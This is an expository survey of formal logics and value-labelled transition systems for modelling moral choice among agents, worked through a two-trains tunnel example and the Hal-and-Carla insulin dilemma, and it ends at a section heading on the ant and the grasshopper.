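# Formal models of moral choice in multi-agent systems: value-labelled transition systems and logics of ethical action

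## How a moral choice is put into a formal model

A formal model of moral choice is a mathematical description of a situation in which agents have options, other agents' choices affect the outcome, and some options are morally better than others. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a robot or a program. Philosophers build these models to find out exactly what a moral principle implies, and computer scientists build them because a machine can check them. Researchers have applied them to problems including the theft of a dose of insulin and courteous driving by self-driving cars.

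The field draws on two older ones, deontic logic and the study of multi-agent systems. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, goes back to Ernst Mally in the 1920s and took its modern form with Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951. The study of multi-agent systems is the branch of computer science that deals with several programs or robots acting in one environment. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a 2016 seminar that brought the two groups together, Fisher, List and colleagues write that engineers can make a machine behave morally either by constraining it with explicit principles or by training it on examples of good and bad conduct. Formal models belong to the first approach. They are attractive because one can prove things about them, but somebody has to write the morality down. Fisher and colleagues concede that nobody has a complete formalisation of common-sense morality, so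 every model of this kind covers only the part its makers chose.

### Two trains and one tunnel

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Co-ordination and Co-operation in Agent Systems* uses an example small enough to write out in full, taken from earlier work on rules for software agents. Two trains run round a circuit in opposite directions. Each has its own track, except in a narrow tunnel where they share one, and they crash if both are in the tunnel at once.

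A state describes everything in the model at one moment. Here each train is away from the tunnel, waiting to enter it, or in it, which gives nine states. Agent E controls the eastbound train and agent W controls the westbound one. At every step, each agent either keeps its train where it is or moves it to the next position (from away to waiting, from waiting to in, or from in to away). A joint action consists of one action by each agent, so there are four. The table shows where each one leads.

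| State | Eastbound | Westbound | Both stay | Only W moves | Only E moves | Both move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | away | away | q0 | q1 | q3 | q5 |
| q1 | away | waiting | q1 | q2 | q5 | q6 |
| q2 | away | in | q2 | q0 | q6 | q3 |
| q3 | waiting | away | q3 | q5 | q4 | q7 |
| q4 | in | away | q4 | q7 | q0 | q1 |
| q5 | waiting | waiting | q5 | q6 | q7 | q8 |
| q6 | waiting | in | q6 | q3 | q8 | q4 |
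| q7 | in | waiting | q7 | q8 | q1 | q2 |
| q8 | in | in | q8 | – | – | – |

The crash is q8. E alone can only narrow the table to two columns. If E moves, that rules out "both stay" and "only W moves", and W's choice determines which of the other two columns applies.

A set of states with labelled moves between them is a transition system. The variety that several of the later cases use is the action-based alternating transition system, or AATS, which Wooldridge and van der Hoek (2005), in *On obligations and normative ability*, used as the basis for a logic of norms. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, restate the definition. An AATS consists of:

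- Q, a finite, non-empty set of states. For the trains, Q runs from q0 to q8.
- q0, the initial state, which is a member of Q. Both trains start away from the tunnel.
- Ag, a finite, non-empty set of agents, here E and W.
- Ac_i, a finite, non-empty set of actions for each agent i. No two agents have an action in common: "E moves" and "W moves" are different actions, so an action always identifies who performed it.
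- ρ, the precondition function. It assigns to each action the set of states in which the agent can perform it.
- τ, the transition function. It takes a state and a joint action of all the agents and returns the next state, so that τ(q5, both move) = q8. The function is partial, meaning that for some combinations of state and joint action it returns nothing.
- Φ, a finite, non-empty set of atomic propositions, the basic statements that are true or false in a state. The trains need six, such as waiting_E and in_W.
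- π, the interpretation function, which assigns to each state the propositions true in it. Thus π(q5) = {waiting_E, waiting_W}.

Transitions in an AATS are deterministic because τ returns a single state. Once every agent has acted, the next state is fixed, and the only thing E does not control is W.

*A Logic for Strategic Reasoning* (van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge, 2005) adds two conditions to the definition. Every agent must have at least one available action in every state, and a joint action must have a result exactly when each agent can perform its own part. The train table meets both conditions. After a crash, in q8, neither train can move, so the last row has three dashes. Each train can still stay, so q8 leads only to itself.

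The definition covers only what is physically possible, and the moral content is added separately. Wooldridge and van der Hoek added norms that restrict which actions an agent may perform in each state. Atkinson and Bench-Capon labelled each transition with the values it promotes or demotes, as the insulin case will show.

### What a group can secure

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a language for stating what agents in such a system can bring about. It appeared in 1997 as a logic for what van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, in *Social Laws in Alternating Time*, call game-like distributed systems. Its central formula, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ, means that the agents in group C have a strategy that guarantees φ, a condition on the future, whatever everyone else does. Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with a self-driving taxi in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent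 Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight*. With the conditions written in words, ⟨⟨taxi⟩⟩ always no fatality means that the taxi can drive so that nobody ever dies, and ⟨⟨taxi, passenger⟩⟩ eventually at destination means that the taxi and passenger can together ensure that they arrive.

In the simplest version, a strategy is a plan that gives an agent one available action for each state. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ is true at a state if the members of C can each adopt a strategy such that φ holds on every infinite course of events that can result, whichever available actions the other agents take. The group commits to its strategies first, so the same strategies must work against everything the others might do.

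E, acting alone from q0, can guarantee that there is never a crash, so ⟨⟨E⟩⟩ always no crash is true. Only q5, q6 and q7 have a move into the crash state, q8. If E chooses to stay in q5 and q6 and to move in q7, then whatever W does, q5 leads to q5 or q6, q6 leads to q6 or q3, and q7 leads to q1 or q2. By symmetry, W can also guarantee that there is never a crash.

However, E alone cannot guarantee that it will at some point be in the tunnel without W. If E never leaves q0, it never arrives. If E moves to the entrance, W can move up at the same time, which leads to q5. There, if E's plan is to stay, W can stay too, and they wait forever. If E's plan is to move, W can move as well, and they crash. E and W together can guarantee E's safe passage by having W stay away while E moves twice, from q0 to q3 to q4.

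*Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2025) shows the same thing with an even smaller model. Two agents each pick action a or action b, and the system changes state only if their picks match. Together the agents can force or prevent the change, but neither can do so alone. A group can therefore have abilities that none of its members has, which matters when deciding who is responsible for an outcome.

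A coalition in ATL is just a set of agents, with no shared purpose implied, and the fact that E and W could co-operate is no evidence that they will. What E can guarantee also depends on what W has committed to. Van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge extend ATL with a way to suppose that an agent commits to a given strategy, which they model by deleting every transition inconsistent with that strategy. If W commits to staying put from q0 onwards, E alone can guarantee a safe passage.

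ATL is appealing in practice because it allows model checking, the automatic and exhaustive testing of whether a model satisfies a formula. For the extended logic just mentioned, van der Hoek and colleagues report that model checking takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. But the models themselves grow quickly as agents are added. Two trains with three positions each have nine states, and ten trains have 59,049. The polynomial-time result also assumes that every agent sees the whole state. Kurpiewski and colleagues note that for agents who see only part of the state and remember everything they have seen, the problem ranges from exponential time to undecidable, which means that no algorithm solves it in general.

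### Why "ought" is not "must"

Deontic logic has three basic operators. O p means that p is obligatory, P p that p is permitted, and F p that p is forbidden. O is enough to define the other two, since p is forbidden when not-p is obligatory and permitted when not-p is not obligatory.

For the trains, Atkinson and Bench-Capon discuss a law with three clauses. The eastbound train should not move when both trains are waiting (q5), or when it is waiting and the westbound train is in the tunnel (q6). The westbound train should not move when it is waiting and the eastbound train is in the tunnel (q7). If both agents comply, the system never reaches q8. The law favours the westbound train, and it does not guarantee that either train makes progress, since a train may stay in the tunnel for ever without breaking it.

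Computer scientists already had a well-developed logic of necessity when they turned to obligations, but it cannot be reused unchanged. In that logic, □p means that p is true in every accessible world, that is, in every alternative that counts as possible from the current world. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) explain the problem in *Algorithmic Ethics*. What is necessary is true, so □p implies p. If □ is read as "ought", then "E ought to stay in q5" implies that E stays in q5, even though agents sometimes break rules.

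The necessity reading also gives no usable guidance once an agent has broken a rule. Suppose E breaks the first clause and enters the tunnel while W stays. The system is now in q7, and W needs to know what it ought to do. Under the necessity reading, "E ought to stay and E does not stay" is a contradiction. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including both "W ought to wait" and "W ought to go".

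The standard remedy is to evaluate O p over only the acceptable alternatives, and to allow that the actual course of events may not be one of them. A weaker principle still holds, that whatever is obligatory is also permitted as long as there is at least one acceptable alternative. *Obligations vs. Abilities of Agents via Deontic ATL*, by Jamroga, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, combines this approach with ATL by adding a relation for the deontic operators to an ATL model. "E can enter" and "E ought not to enter" can then both be true in q5.

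A cruder method is to delete the transitions that violate a norm and check what holds in the remaining system. This is a good way to test whether the norm would work if everyone obeyed it. It can't show what happens when someone disobeys, because the violating transitions have been removed.

### Where the verdict comes from

None of these formal methods determines which acts are wrong. Fisher and colleagues note that many logical formalisms can accommodate several competing moral theories. Those theories fall into three broad families.

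A consequentialist judges an act by how good its outcome is compared with the outcomes of the alternatives. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, measure how good an outcome is by the total welfare of everyone affected.

A deontologist holds that duties and rights make some acts obligatory or wrong even when violating them would lead to a better outcome. On this view, a promise binds the person who made it even if breaking it would do somewhat more good.

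A virtue ethicist asks what an honest or courageous person would do in the circumstances. The answer depends more on judgement than on a formula, which is probably why virtue ethics gets so little space in this literature.

Fisher and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon on which the first two families can reach different verdicts. Equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes, and the match will not be over for an hour. A utilitarian who simply adds up welfare has to accept that, with enough viewers, Jones should wait. A deontologist can reply that Jones has a claim to be rescued that no number of mildly annoyed viewers outweighs.

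With several agents, an action may not have a single outcome. At q5, staying takes E to q5 or q6 and moving takes E to q7 or q8, depending on what W does. A consequentialist in E's position therefore cannot just rank the two actions by their outcomes, and needs either a forecast of W's action or a principle for choosing without one. A deontologist who accepts the first clause of the law stays put and needs no forecast.

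Some philosophers argue that the contrast is shallow, since any deontological theory becomes consequentialist if "a rule was broken" counts as a consequence. The seminar's participants thought that, for some theories, this requires a definition of "consequence" too broad to be of much use to anyone programming a machine. Franz Dietrich and Christian List proposed a more neutral format, in which a moral theory is a function that takes a set of available options and returns the permissible ones. The function is derived from which properties of the options matter in the context and which combinations of properties are better than others. At q5 such a function might take {stay, move} and return {stay}, either because moving risks a crash or because it breaks a rule. A model can therefore identify the right action without showing why it is right.

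### Can, ought and blame

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas distinguish four statements that are often conflated in ordinary talk about machines: the car *will* change lanes, it *can* change lanes, it *sees to it that* it changes lanes, and it *ought to* change lanes. If the car skids into the next lane, the first statement is true and the third is false. Stit logic, which the section on traffic rules explains, is designed to express the third.

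A moral analysis should distinguish what an agent can do, what it ought to do, and whether it is to blame afterwards. Most philosophers accept that an agent ought to do something only if it can. If "can" means "can guarantee", as it does in ATL, then a rule that E must get safely through the tunnel is defective, because E cannot guarantee this alone. The same rule is acceptable when addressed to E and W jointly, because together they can guarantee it.

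Blame concerns what has already happened, and the answers to the other two questions do not determine it. Suppose both trains move in q5 and collide. Either E or W could have prevented the crash by staying, but the three-clause law required only E to stay, and W broke no rule. If blame falls on everyone who could have prevented the harm, both are to blame, but if it falls only on those who violated a norm, only E is.

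## The insulin dilemma in a transition system labelled with values

Hal and Carla are both diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die unless he gets more very soon, but he has no time to buy any. Carla keeps a supply in her house, which Hal does not have permission to enter. If he breaks in and takes it, he will live, but Carla will soon need it herself. She will get more only if she or Hal has money.

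The legal philosopher Jules Coleman held that the threat to Hal's life justifies the theft, but that Hal then owes Carla compensation. George Christie objected that the theft would also be justified if Hal were penniless, since no one should die because of poverty. He reasoned that if Hal does no wrong when he cannot pay, he has no obligation to pay when he can.

In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon turned the insulin dilemma into a transition system in 2006 and extended the analysis in 2008. They wanted software agents that could reason about a particular situation instead of looking up a rule. They took this view of morality from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that serious moral reasoning starts from the case and arrives at principles afterwards. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) test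 an algorithm on a version of the dilemma with probabilities.

### Marking the moves

Each state specifies whether each agent has insulin, has money and is alive. An agent with insulin is always alive, which leaves six combinations for each agent and 36 states for the pair. The story can start in any of four states, q0 to q3 (numbered separately from those of the trains). In all four, Carla has insulin and Hal does not. In q0 neither has money, in q1 only Carla does, in q2 only Hal does, and in q3 both do.

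Four joint actions matter:

- j0: both do nothing.
- j1: Hal takes Carla's insulin and Carla does nothing.
- j2: Carla buys insulin and Hal does nothing.
- j3: Hal compensates Carla and Carla does nothing. Compensating means buying insulin for her or, if she already has some, giving her money.

If Hal does nothing at the start, he dies and the story ends. If he takes the insulin, a second step follows. The table lists every course of events, with the value it harms in brackets.

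| Start | Who has money | j0: Hal dies | j1, then j0: Carla dies | j1, then j2: Carla buys | j1, then j3: Hal compensates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | neither | q5 (L_H) | q4, q12 (L_C) | – | – |
| q1 | Carla | q7 (L_H) | q6, q13 (L_C) | q6, q14 (F_C) | – |
| q2 | Hal | q9 (L_H) | q8, q15 (L_C) | – | q8, q14 (F_H) |
| q3 | both | q11 (L_H) | q10, q18 (L_C) | q10, q17 (F_C) | q10, q16 (F_H) |

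L stands for life and F for freedom, meaning the ability to act, and the subscript identifies the person. A move demotes a person's life if they die and their freedom if they run out of money. Each value is a named good without a number, so the model doesn't specify how much money a life is worth.

An AATS+V is an AATS with two added components. The first is V, a finite, non-empty set of values. The second is a valuation function δ, which takes a pair of states and a value and returns + if the move from the first state to the second promotes the value, – if it demotes the value, and = if it does neither. For example, δ(q2, q9, L_H) = –, because Hal dies in that move. The move from q2 to q8, in which Hal takes the insulin, gets = for all four values. Any harm to Carla comes one step later.

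### Arguments and critical questions

Atkinson and Bench-Capon put the reasons supplied by the labels into a standard form called an argument scheme: in circumstances R, the agent should perform action A, which will bring about new circumstances S, which will realise goal G, which will promote value V. A negative form of the scheme recommends an action to avoid circumstances in which some value is demoted.

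The scheme refines one by Douglas Walton, who treated arguments about action as presumptions that stand until someone raises a critical question the proponent cannot answer. Walton listed four such questions. Atkinson split Walton's notion of a goal into circumstances, goal and value, which brought the number to sixteen, and the move to joint actions added a seventeenth.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon also translated the scheme into the language of the transition system. Agent i should do its part in joint action j in state q if j leads to a state q′, some proposition is true in q′ that was false in q, and δ(q, q′, v) = + for one of i's values v. Most of the critical questions concern disputes about the facts or about how to set up the model. Four of them matter most for the choice itself:

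- CQ8 asks whether the action has a side effect that demotes the value it was meant to promote. Formally, δ(q, q′, v) = –.
- CQ9 asks whether it has a side effect that demotes some other value w, so that δ(q, q′, w) = –.
- CQ11 asks whether it rules out another action that would promote some other value. There must be a different joint action that leads from q to a state q″ with δ(q, q″, w) = +.
- CQ17 asks whether the other agent is sure to do its part. The question has force when i's own action also belongs to a different joint action with a different result.

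Because L_H and L_C are separate values, the danger to Carla falls under CQ9. If the model used a single value, "life", the same objection would fall under CQ8. A plan in which Hal takes the insulin and Carla buys more can be challenged under CQ17, since Carla may decide to keep her money.

Applying the scheme and the questions to the insulin case produces thirteen arguments, A1 to A13. Some are plain statements of fact, such as A6, "Carla has no money", and A9, "Hal has money". The following five do most of the work:

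- A1: Hal should take the insulin, because otherwise he dies (L_H).
- A2: where Carla has no money, Hal should not take it, because she would die (L_C). This attacks A1.
- A3: Hal should take it and compensate her, so that she stays alive and keeps her money (L_C and F_C). This attacks A2.
- A5: where Hal has money, he should take it and Carla should buy more, so that she stays alive and he keeps his money (L_C and F_H). This attacks A2, and A3 and A5 attack each other.
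- A12: Hal should take it and not compensate her, so that he keeps his money (F_H). This attacks A3.

In the published list, A12 attacks A5, but the evaluation that follows works only if A12 attacks A3. An attack on A3 also fits A12's recommendation.

### When an attack succeeds

Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* gives a method for deciding which arguments survive. It builds on the work of Phan Minh Dung, who represented a dispute as only a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which. Bench-Capon thought this left out something important about moral and political disputes. Suppose one person argues for a higher income tax because it promotes equality, and another argues against it because enterprise deserves a reward. The arguments conflict, but neither person has to withdraw, because each can accept that the other has a point and still rank the two values differently.

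A value-based argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments, an attack relation, a set of values, a function that assigns a value to each argument, and a preference relation over the values. The preference relation belongs to an audience, which is anyone who judges the arguments by that ranking. An argument A defeats an argument B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not prefer B's value to A's. An attack therefore succeeds if the audience ranks the two arguments' values equally.

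A preferred extension is a set of arguments that an audience can hold together. No argument in the set defeats another, and if an argument outside the set defeats a member, some member defeats that argument in turn. The audience cannot add more arguments to the set without breaking one of these conditions.

Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it is accepted under every ranking of the values. In a ring of three arguments, r1 attacks r2, r2 attacks b, and b attacks r1. Both r1 and r2 appeal to the value red, and b appeals to blue. If the audience prefers blue, r2's attack on b fails, b defeats r1, and the preferred extension is {b, r2}. If the audience prefers red, b's attack on r1 fails, r1 defeats r2, and the preferred extension is {r1, b}. Since b is in both extensions, it is objectively acceptable, and two people who rank the values differently must still agree about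 it.

Statements of fact need special treatment, because nobody can choose them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give them the value "truth" and have every audience rank it first. They describe this as a convenient device.

### Hal has money and Carla has none

The facts A6 and A9 hold in q2. A6 defeats A5 because Carla cannot buy insulin without money. That leaves a chain in which A12 attacks A3, A3 attacks A2, and A2 attacks A1.

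The morally correct order ranks life above freedom and gives both people's interests equal weight: (L_H = L_C) > (F_H = F_C). Nothing attacks A12, so it is in the extension. Its attack on A3 fails because Carla's life outranks Hal's freedom. A3 is therefore also in the extension, and it defeats A2 because both arguments appeal to Carla's life. With A2 defeated, A1 is in the extension as well. Hal should take the insulin and compensate Carla, which leads to q14, where both are alive and neither has money.

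Suppose Hal is selfish and ranks the values L_H > F_H > L_C > F_C. A12 is in as before, but this time it defeats A3, because Hal cares more about his money than about Carla's life. Nothing is left to defeat A2, so A2 is in. Its attack on A1 fails because Hal's life outranks Carla's, and A1 is in too. Hal takes the insulin and keeps his money, and Carla dies in q15.

In the selfish case, the extension contains both a reason to take the insulin and a reason not to. Hal has no answer to A2 but ranks it lower. To choose an action from an extension, Atkinson and Bench-Capon count only effective arguments, those that make no unsuccessful attack. A2's attack on A1 fails, so A2 does not affect what Hal does.

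The other three starting states work the same way. The table assumes that every audience ranks each person's life above that person's freedom, since a person must be alive to exercise freedom.

| State | Hal should take the insulin if | Hal should compensate if |
|---|---|---|
| q0 (neither has money) | L_H > L_C > F_C | never, since he cannot |
| q1 (only Carla) | L_H > F_C | never, since he cannot |
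| q2 (only Hal) | L_H > F_C | L_C > F_H |
| q3 (both) | L_H > F_C | F_C > F_H; if F_H > F_C, Carla buys |

The condition L_H > F_C comes from A11, the objection that Hal should not leave Carla out of pocket. A11 applies where Carla has money and Hal has none, so strictly it belongs only in q1, but the evaluation includes it in every state. This error matters little because it affects only an audience that values Carla's money above Hal's life.

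Christie was right that a penniless Hal may take the insulin, at least in q1. But it does not follow in this model that a Hal with money owes nothing, because the obligation in q2 depends on A3, which is available only when Hal can pay. Coleman's rule is also too broad. In q3, where both have money, the morally correct order gives two preferred extensions, one with A3 and one with A5, so Hal may compensate Carla or leave her to pay.

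The verdict in q0 is less secure. When neither has money, one of the two must die, and the morally correct order ranks their lives equally. Yet under the framework, taking the insulin is not justified, because A2 attacks A1, A1 does not attack A2, and an attack between equals succeeds. If the two arguments attacked each other, as A3 and A5 do, there would be two preferred extensions and either choice would be acceptable. The value order leaves the choice open, so the verdict depends on the direction of the attack.

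### Five ways to rank the values

Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare five value orders. All five rank each person's life above that person's freedom, but they differ in how Hal weighs his own life and freedom against Carla's. The conditions in the previous table give the following results.

| Order | Hal's ranking | q0 | q1 | q2 | q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally correct | (L_H = L_C) > (F_H = F_C) | leave | take | take and compensate | take; compensate or not |
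| Self-interested | L_H > L_C > F_H > F_C | take | take | take and compensate | take only |
| Selfish | L_H > F_H > L_C > F_C | take | take | take only | take only |
| Noble | L_C > L_H > F_C > F_H | leave | take | take and compensate | take and compensate |
| Sacrificial | L_C > F_C > L_H > F_H | leave | leave | take only if he compensates | take only if he compensates |

Both a self-interested and a selfish Hal put themselves first, but the self-interested Hal still ranks any life above any money, while the selfish Hal ranks his own money above Carla's life. In q2, Carla's survival depends on which of these rankings Hal holds.

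The verdicts also depend on what Hal knows. He knows whether he has money but not whether Carla does, so he cannot tell q0 from q1 or q2 from q3. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore require an action to come out justified, under one and the same value order, in every state that Hal might be in. They then grade actions by the order that justifies them:

- If the morally correct order justifies an action, the action is obligatory.
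- If the morally correct order does not settle the matter, an action that the self-interested order justifies is excusable, one that the noble order justifies is praiseworthy, and one that the sacrificial order justifies is supererogatory, which means beyond what morality asks.
- If only the selfish order justifies an action, the action is prudent for Hal but morally impermissible.

Suppose Hal has money. Taking the insulin is obligatory, because the morally correct order supports it in both q2 and q3. Compensation is harder to settle. The morally correct and self-interested orders both require it in q2, but in q3 the morally correct order leaves it open and the self-interested order rejects it. The noble and sacrificial orders support compensation in both q2 and q3, and only the selfish order supports keeping the money in both. Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude that Hal must compensate to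 act morally.

This conclusion fits awkwardly with their own grades. The second rule makes compensating merely praiseworthy, yet it is the only option open to a decent person who does not know Carla's finances. An act that someone must do to avoid wrongdoing would normally count as a duty.

Suppose Hal has no money. Under both the morally correct and noble orders, he should take the insulin in q1 and leave it in q0. He should take it in both states only under the self-interested and selfish orders, and leave it in both only under the sacrificial order. Either choice may turn out wrong. If Hal takes the insulin and the state is q0, he has put his own life ahead of Carla's. If he leaves it and the state is q1, he dies to save her the price of some insulin. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call taking it excusable because nobody could reasonably expect Hal to rank Carla's money above his life.

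### Four possible laws

Could a legislature simply tell people like Hal what to do? Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that a just law treats citizens equally, so that the legislator has to use the morally correct order. They also assume that the legislator wants the best available outcome from each starting state. That is q14 from q1 and q2, and either q16 or q17 from q3. From q0 somebody dies whatever happens, and the legislator has no preference about who. They consider four laws:

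1. Anyone in Hal's position must take the insulin. In q2 this lets Hal keep his money while Carla dies, and in q0 it favours Hal's life over hers.
2. Anyone in Hal's position must not take the insulin unless he pays compensation. In q1 Hal dies although Carla could easily have replaced what he took.
3. Anyone in Hal's position may take the insulin but must compensate if he can. Atkinson and Bench-Capon find that this reaches a good outcome from every state, but in q3 it decides in Carla's favour who ends up with money.
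4. Anyone in Hal's position must take the insulin and must compensate if he can. The outcomes are good, but the law favours Hal in q0 and Carla in q3.

None of the four laws is both effective and even-handed. A strictly neutral legislature can only permit Hal to take the insulin and permit him to pay, and must then trust him not to be selfish in q2. Atkinson and Bench-Capon accept that a legislature might reasonably choose the third law, favouring Carla somewhat in q3 to protect her in q2. Even that law relies on Hal's choices slightly more than they say, since a sacrificial Hal in q1 could choose not to use the permission and die needlessly.

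### Running the case as a program

Two computer simulations followed. The first, by Chorley, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Automating Argumentation for Deliberation in Cases of Conflict of Interest*, needed a fuller description of the world. In the story, Hal has no time to buy insulin, but nothing in the original states prevents him from buying it, so a program would generate an argument for Hal to go shopping. The programmers added a proposition for whether the shops are open. They gave health three levels (dead, critical and good), because otherwise Carla could die after Hal had compensated her but before she reached a shop. They also gave money three levels, so that compensating Carla makes a difference even if she already has some. Each agent now has sixteen possible states, and the pair has 256 instead of 36.

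The program generates every argument for each agent and ranks the arguments by that agent's values. It tests the highest-ranked argument first against three possible objections: the action might lead to a state the agent wants to avoid, the other agent might fail to do its part, or the desired state might lead only to worse ones. An agent may dismiss the first objection if the other agent also has a reason to avoid the bad state and no stronger reason to reach it.

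Chorley and colleagues describe a full run in which both agents are selfish and both have money. Hal takes the insulin. Carla is still in good health, but someone now has to pay for a new supply. Hal would like Carla to buy it and Carla would like Hal to compensate her, so each considers doing nothing. If neither acts, Carla's health will become critical, but each dismisses this danger because the other has a reason to avoid it. Both do nothing, and Carla's health becomes critical. At the next step she buys the insulin herself.

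The agents' reasoning has led them into the state that each had ruled out. An agent can safely dismiss a risk by relying on the other to prevent it only if the other is not doing the same. The section on the Ultimatum Game returns to the separate problem of estimating what others will do.

The second simulation, in Chorley and Bench-Capon's *Modelling State Intervention*, adds a government as a third agent, called the State (capitalised to distinguish it from the states of the system). The State can give a citizen insulin, which costs it money, and it can fine a citizen who has taken someone else's insulin without paying. It values its citizens' lives (L), their freedom (F) and its own finances (F_S). A single argumentation framework no longer suffices, because some arguments address the State and others address Carla, and these two agents rank the values differently. The arguments therefore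 cannot all be evaluated for one audience, which is why the problem called for a simulation.

The table gives the results when both citizens are selfish. In every run Hal takes the insulin and does not compensate.

| The State's order | Neither has money | Only Hal | Only Carla | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L > F_S > F | gives insulin | fines Hal, gives insulin | gives insulin | fines Hal, gives insulin |
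| L > F > F_S | gives insulin | gives insulin | gives insulin | gives insulin |
| F_S > L > F | does nothing | fines Hal | does nothing; Carla buys | fines Hal; Carla buys |

A State that puts life first can save both citizens even when neither has money, which no choice by Hal and Carla could achieve. But Carla then stops buying insulin. She knows that the State will not let her die, so she keeps her money and relies on the State to supply her, even where it would rather she paid. She buys her own insulin only when she believes that the State puts its finances above her life. Chorley and Bench-Capon point out that she would die if she wrongly expected the State to supply her.

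Hal's behaviour also changes, although the table does not show it. A selfish Hal would not have compensated Carla in any case. A self-interested Hal would have done so in q2, where her life was at stake. Once the State removes that danger, only money is at stake, and he ranks his own above hers. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that with a State willing to give insulin, only a noble or sacrificial Hal compensates. They worry that a well-meaning State may discourage people from developing a moral sense.

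Chorley and Bench-Capon suggest that the State could supply insulin only to people who cannot afford it, or set the fine high enough that compensating Carla is cheaper. They also suggest giving citizens a further value, respect for law, which is demoted for as long as Hal owes Carla anything. Each repair has conditions. For example, the means test suits only a State that ranks its finances above its citizens' money, and respect for law changes Hal's behaviour only if he ranks it high enough.

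All of these results follow from value orders and rules that the programmers supplied. They show what selfish or noble agents would do under those rules, but they are not evidence of how many people are selfish. They serve more as a worked calculation. For example, a policy maker who ran the second simulation would notice that free insulin removes Carla's reason to pay. Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare this with Britain's decision to introduce prescription charges for people who could afford them.

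### What the labels cannot express

The original question was whether Hal may break into Carla's house, but the model does not include the break-in. Its values are life and freedom, and Hal harms neither by entering without permission.

Adding a value such as respect for property would not be enough, because δ labels pairs of states. Suppose Hal could also ask Carla for the insulin and she handed it over. Asking and stealing would both lead from q2 to q8, where Hal has the insulin and Carla does not. Since δ can label the pair (q2, q8) in only one way, theft and gift must promote and demote the same values. The model can compare outcomes, but it cannot represent the view that some ways of reaching an outcome are wrong in themselves.

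One remedy is to record the history in the state. The second simulation does this with a proposition that becomes true when Hal takes the insulin and false when he compensates Carla. States in which Hal owes Carla compensation are then distinct from states in which he does not, so δ can treat them differently. But every such proposition multiplies the number of states, and the modeller has to know in advance which parts of the past will matter.

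The model handles Christie's argument no better than it handles the break-in. Christie held that no one should die because of poverty, which is a claim about fairness between rich and poor. Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat the common good as the sum of individuals' goods and set equality aside for simplicity. In their model, Hal's poverty limits what he can do but is never itself a reason for any action.

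The formal scheme also cannot generate some of the arguments it is supposed to, because it covers only one step. Taking the insulin is neutral for every value at the first step, but A2, the objection that Carla will die, and A3 both depend on the second. Within a single model, nobody can raise CQ8 against a correctly formed argument, because an argument for an action requires δ(q, q′, v) = + while CQ8 requires δ(q, q′, v) = – for the same states and value. The function cannot return both.

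### Adding goals

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *States, goals and values* (2016) revises the scheme to deal with some of these limits. It concedes that the earlier version mentions goals but has no proper place for them. A goal was only a list of basic propositions, so an agent could satisfy it in just one way and nobody could dispute whether it had been met. The labels also had no reasons attached, so two people who disagreed about whether a move promoted happiness simply had different models, and neither could justify their own.

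The revised version introduces defined terms, such as "crash" in the train example, which holds when both trains are in the tunnel. A goal can be a defined term, a basic proposition, the negation of a basic proposition, or a combination of these. There are four kinds of goal. An achievement goal is false now and the agent wants to make it true. A remedy goal is true now and the agent wants to make it false. A maintenance goal is true and should stay true, and an avoidance goal is false and should stay false.

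A set of rules, written Δ, then replaces the function δ. Each rule gives the reason for a label by linking a value to a goal. In the insulin case, the rule behind the label F_C would look like this:

affects(F_C, current, next, –) if holds(money_C, current, true) and holds(money_C, next, false)

Under this rule, a move demotes Carla's freedom if she has money before it and none after it. Someone who thinks that spending a little money is no loss of freedom can reject this specific rule. If no rule applies to a move, the move is neutral.

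Each agent can have its own version of Δ. *States, goals and values* gives the example of Mary and Jane, who are each offered a well-paid job in Australia while their partners stay in Britain. They agree on the facts and both value happiness, but Jane has a rule that success promotes happiness, and Mary has a rule that separation from a partner demotes it. Jane accepts the job, and Mary declines as long as she ranks happiness above money. Under the old scheme they could only label the same move differently. Now Mary can ask Jane whether she will really be happy so far from her partner, and Jane might change her mind. If Jane comes to accept both rules, the same move will both promote and demote her happiness, which is the situation CQ8 was meant to capture. She settles it by deciding which rule takes priority.

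Different rules can also break a deadlock. Suppose both trains are waiting at the tunnel, moving promotes progress, and a crash demotes safety. If both agents prefer safety, both wait forever. But suppose E's rules count entering the tunnel as progress only when it is safe to enter, and W knows this. W can then work out that E has no argument for moving. This answers CQ17, and W can go first.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon addressed the one-step limit in separate work published in 2014. The problem of distinguishing theft from gift remains. *States, goals and values* allows a move to get its label from an action with intrinsic value, but δ and the rules in Δ refer only to the current state and the next one. Taking Carla's insulin and receiving it from her therefore carry the same labels unless the modeller writes the difference into the state.

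## The ant and the grasshopper: norms justified and broken by appeal to values

In Aesop's fable, an ant spends the summer storing food while a grasshopper sings. When winter comes, the grasshopper asks for help, the ant refuses, and the grasshopper starves. In the biblical parable of the prodigal son, a young man wastes his inheritance and comes home destitute, and his father takes him back. Bex, Atkinson and Bench-Capon modelled both stories with a single AATS+V. The ant and the father are at the same point in the diagram but choose differently, so they must rank their values differently.

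### One diagram for two stories

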